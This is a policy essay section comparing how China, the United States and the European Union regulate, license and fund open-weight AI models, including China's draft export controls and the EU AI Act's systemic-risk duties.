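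## What governments require or encourage

Unlike the rules a developer sets for itself, a law can't be abandoned when a competitor gets ahead. Governments can require tests or a licence before a developer publishes weights, and they can fund the use of models that are already public. China matters most for the supply of new weights, because its companies release most of the leading open models.

### China's draft export rules

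On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to a national catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts 23 that concern AI, of which six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

For large models, the draft covers weights, source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A company would need a licence to export these if the model met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, examined which Chinese models met the tests in October.

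| Test | Threshold | Chinese models above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing used in training | 10^26 operations | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Rank | Top ten in the world for performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure | Depends on the ranking, and the draft doesn't name one |

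The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the size and rank tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could endanger national security or the economy if leaked. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and the Beijing lawyers instead list training on such data as a separate reason for needing a licence.

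The third test could cover models that are neither large nor especially capable. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models would qualify through heavy use, and a model could also need a licence because it was among the ten safest in the world. The size test is easier to avoid, since a developer could keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters. But Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

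The proposed bans depend more on a system's purpose. They would cover AI that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems by writing malicious code and altering it to escape detection. They would also cover powerful agents for use in those settings and models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category than important data. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence if it met certain benchmarks, which is consistent with its usefulness to both attackers and defenders.

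### How China would license open releases

The draft treats open releases leniently. In its published answers to questions about the draft, the Commerce Ministry says that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls. A company that wants to open-source a restricted model for the first time could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would essentially allow the export as soon as the company reported it. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's aim is to support an open-source AI ecosystem.

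A company would need no export licence to sell hosted access abroad, but it would need an ordinary licence to give the weights of a restricted model to one foreign bank to run on the bank's own computers. That procedure is stricter than the one for releasing the weights publicly, even though the transfer to the bank carries less risk of misuse. The bank could promise to keep the weights secure and let the developer inspect its use, while nobody could supervise the people who downloaded a public copy.

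The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, and that separate controls address security. Open releases have won Chinese companies users and engineers abroad, so the government has a reason to exempt these releases from the controls.

An automatic licence won't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it does let officials know what the company is about to publish. Officials could also tighten the procedure later, for example by making licences for the most capable hacking models discretionary. Akin notes only that the easier procedure "may be available" for restricted technologies, and the government has not published all the details of the procedure.

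### Which parts are in force

Companies have had to register since 16 October before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way by then. The licences and bans are still only proposals. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes them as proposals.

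Registration doesn't seem to have slowed releases so far. Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports, citing Chinese state media, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing by 23 October, a week after the requirement began. MiniMax told Reuters that its registration covered recent models and some upcoming ones. Two quick approvals during a consultation are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they thought dangerous.

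The draft may even bring some releases forward. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the final version takes effect, because the controls don't cover public technology. The incentive is small unless companies doubt the ministry's promise that automatic licences will be easy to get.

Companies influenced the draft before the public saw it. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) reports that officials began work in the first half of 2026, consulted leading developers and adjusted some of the technical criteria. This consultation may help explain why the ministry devotes so much of its answers to what the rules do not affect.

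### Xi's speech and the safety framework

The draft follows a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi's next point was about risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese officials have long paired development with security, and Webster thinks they have not decided how to balance the two for open models.

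He reasons that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. He thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already monitors the platforms they would have to organise on. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might eventually judge models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

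The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, takes a similar position. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still calls innovation the first priority, although the preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that models may improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. The committee issued this third version of the framework on 14 September, under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

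The framework is guidance, but binding rules may follow in related areas. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Ding and Anderson write that the country's main economic planning body said in early November it was speeding up new safety standards for developers. If such standards required developers to show that a model stays safe after users modify it, they could restrict open weights more than the export rules do.

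### The United States

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised a supportive environment for open-source and open-weight models and left release decisions to developers. Its main reasons were that start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data need such models, and that American ones could become global standards. It also asked the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The administration therefore supported both the release and the use of open models, without treating the two as alternatives.

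Earlier American policy was also lenient towards published weights. The NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting them and advised the government to monitor the risks. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish information about safety, uses the same threshold.

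The threats of sanctions and bans that followed Kimi K3 in July 2026 concerned Chinese models. Banning American businesses from using them could protect those businesses from hijacking or political bias but, as Amodei pointed out, would not stop criminals or hostile governments from using the models.

The US government has more power over hosted models than over open-weight ones, as the temporary restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos showed. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to bar foreign nationals from using the two models.

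Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, rejects a ban on American open-weight models, expecting Chinese models to fill the gap. He wants the government to promise to pay any American developer that produces a frontier open-weight model that meets set performance and safety standards. He also wants agencies to prefer open models where they need to customise or host a model, and he wants closed developers to sell American open-model companies the right to distil the closed models.

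Hedlin assumes that American researchers can find ways to remove dangerous capabilities and make safeguards hard to strip out. Nobody has yet done this reliably for a capable model. The payment could still encourage them to try, if the government paid only for models that passed tests after skilled attackers had fine-tuned them. But if the government set a demanding standard for performance and a vague one for safety, it would be paying developers to publish more dangerous models.

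### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it freely, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

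Many open-weight models may not qualify as open source under the EU's AI Act. Guidelines issued by the European Commission in July 2025 rule out licences that allow only non-commercial use or exclude companies with many users. Developers who use such licences have to do the full paperwork, even though they publish their weights.

The exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market or spread widely through society. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as size, capabilities and number of users.

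The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Legislators said early notice matters especially for open-weight models, because a developer may find it harder to comply with the law after publishing the weights.

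This is close to the first premise of the second course. A developer that can't reduce a serious risk in any modified copy may have no lawful way to publish a model above the threshold, though legislators did not conclude that developers should withhold every such model. How strict the rule is depends on what the Commission accepts as adequate risk reduction. A developer could submit tests of a version fine-tuned to be dangerous, like OpenAI's, or only tests of the model as released.

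As adopted, the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, starting in August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer can't fully obey such an order once the weights are public.

### One model in three places

Suppose a company trains a model with 2.2 trillion parameters, of which 60 billion are active for any one token, on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the total is roughly

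6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.44 × 10^25 operations.

The model is therefore above the European computing threshold and the Chinese size threshold, but it uses only about a seventh of the computing needed to reach the threshold in China's draft. The table covers the case in which the company is based where it releases the model and China adopts its draft unchanged.

| | China | United States | European Union |
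| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold crossed | 2 trillion parameters | None; California's is 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| To publish the weights | The company reports the export and gets an automatic licence | Federal policy leaves the decision to the company | The company notifies the Commission, then tests the model and reduces systemic risks |
| To offer hosted access only | No export licence; China's rules for domestic AI services still apply | Federal policy leaves the decision to the company | The same duties as for publishing |

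The European rule also applies to hosted access, but the company can comply more easily there because it can filter and monitor requests. The law therefore gives the company a reason to keep this model's weights private, though it slightly favours publishing a smaller model under a genuinely open licence. The result resembles tiered release, with models sorted first by the amount of computing used to train them.

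Suppose the company then rebuilds the model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Training now takes 1.92 × 10^25 operations, a third more than before, and the model is probably better. It falls below China's size threshold, though it would still need a licence if it ranked in a top ten. The European duties don't change.

Like the size limits that some developers use, these thresholds can show which models to examine closely, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is.

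### What governments spend on adoption

Governments' descriptions of their AI budgets make it hard to separate spending on adoption from spending on new models. The same public supercomputer, for example, can train a national model and help a small firm run an existing one. The programmes below, most from 2025, show which kind of spending governments emphasise, but not how much each government spends in total.

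| | Public computing and funding | Procurement and use | New models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers and 300 million in vouchers for using models | The central government's "AI Plus" plan aims for AI agents and devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 | Companies build the leading models |
| United States | The National Science Foundation runs a pilot that gives researchers computing time | OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their closed models for $1 | The foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million for open scientific models |
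| European Union | "AI factories" give start-ups and small firms access to supercomputers | The Apply AI strategy set aside about €1 billion for adoption and encourages public bodies to consider open-source AI | OpenEuroLLM has a budget of €37.4 million for multilingual open models |

Shanghai's vouchers for using models come closest to supporting the use of open models already released, because firms can spend them without anyone releasing new weights. But firms may also spend them on closed models, and the vouchers do little for organisations that lack engineers. The EU also funds help for users, though its €1 billion covers many industries and is not reserved for open models.

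The American $1 offers show how procurement can work against open models. An agency that adopts an open model has to pay for computing, testing and staff, while a closed service at a nominal price includes most of that. An agency that chooses the closed service may save money in the first year but find it expensive to leave when the price rises. Hedlin mentions a programme that promotes open-weight models, the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative.

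His proposed payment for new models would have to be in the tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion, it would equal the first-year cost of about 65,000 projects like the health service's, at the earlier estimate of $305,000 each when ten services share the work. Many of those projects would fail or attract few users, and a good new model could serve millions of people. Even so, a government could give a great deal of help with existing models for what it would spend competing at the frontier.

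Governments can combine the two approaches more cheaply than Hedlin suggests by supporting the use of existing models and building a new one only when no existing model is adequate, as the Swiss did with Apertus for their national languages.

### Whether limits only move release elsewhere

Moving abroad to escape national limits is difficult, though opponents of such limits often argue that companies will do so, or that foreign developers will publish the same capabilities anyway. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, had already relocated to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed. Under Announcement No. 48, transferring Chinese technology to a foreign owner now requires registration.

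The European rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a developer can't avoid them by moving, but it can refuse to serve that market. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images, blaming Europe's unpredictable regulation, and its licence for Llama 3.2 denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to the image-processing versions. This kept law-abiding European companies from using the weights, though anyone willing to break the licence could still get a copy.

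The argument about foreign developers is stronger, but how strong depends on which country acts. Suppose the best Chinese open model trails the closed frontier by five months, and the best open model from anywhere else trails it by ten. If only China stopped releasing models, the public would wait another five months for each capability. The wait would not change if only the United States stopped, because the Chinese models would still appear first, and American users would just have fewer domestic models to choose from.

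A limit agreed by the United States and China would last longer than one set by either country alone. Hedlin cites a count in which American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and France and Britain one each. Such an agreement could therefore cover nearly all the developers likely to reach the frontier soon. The two governments have begun to talk, and KSAT reports progress towards a channel for warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

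Hedlin thinks the United States would negotiate better if it had frontier open-weight models of its own, because China might otherwise see any proposal to limit such models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The point about trust is fair, but any harm from the models would come before the negotiations ended. The United States could also show good faith by subjecting its closed models to the same tests as open-weight ones. Amodei has proposed such tests for all sufficiently capable models.

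The benefits of supporting adoption don't depend on what other governments do. If a foreign company publishes a better model next month, a clinic that has learned to test and supervise an older one can switch to it sooner. A country that spends on adoption therefore benefits even if its attempt to delay the release of new weights fails.
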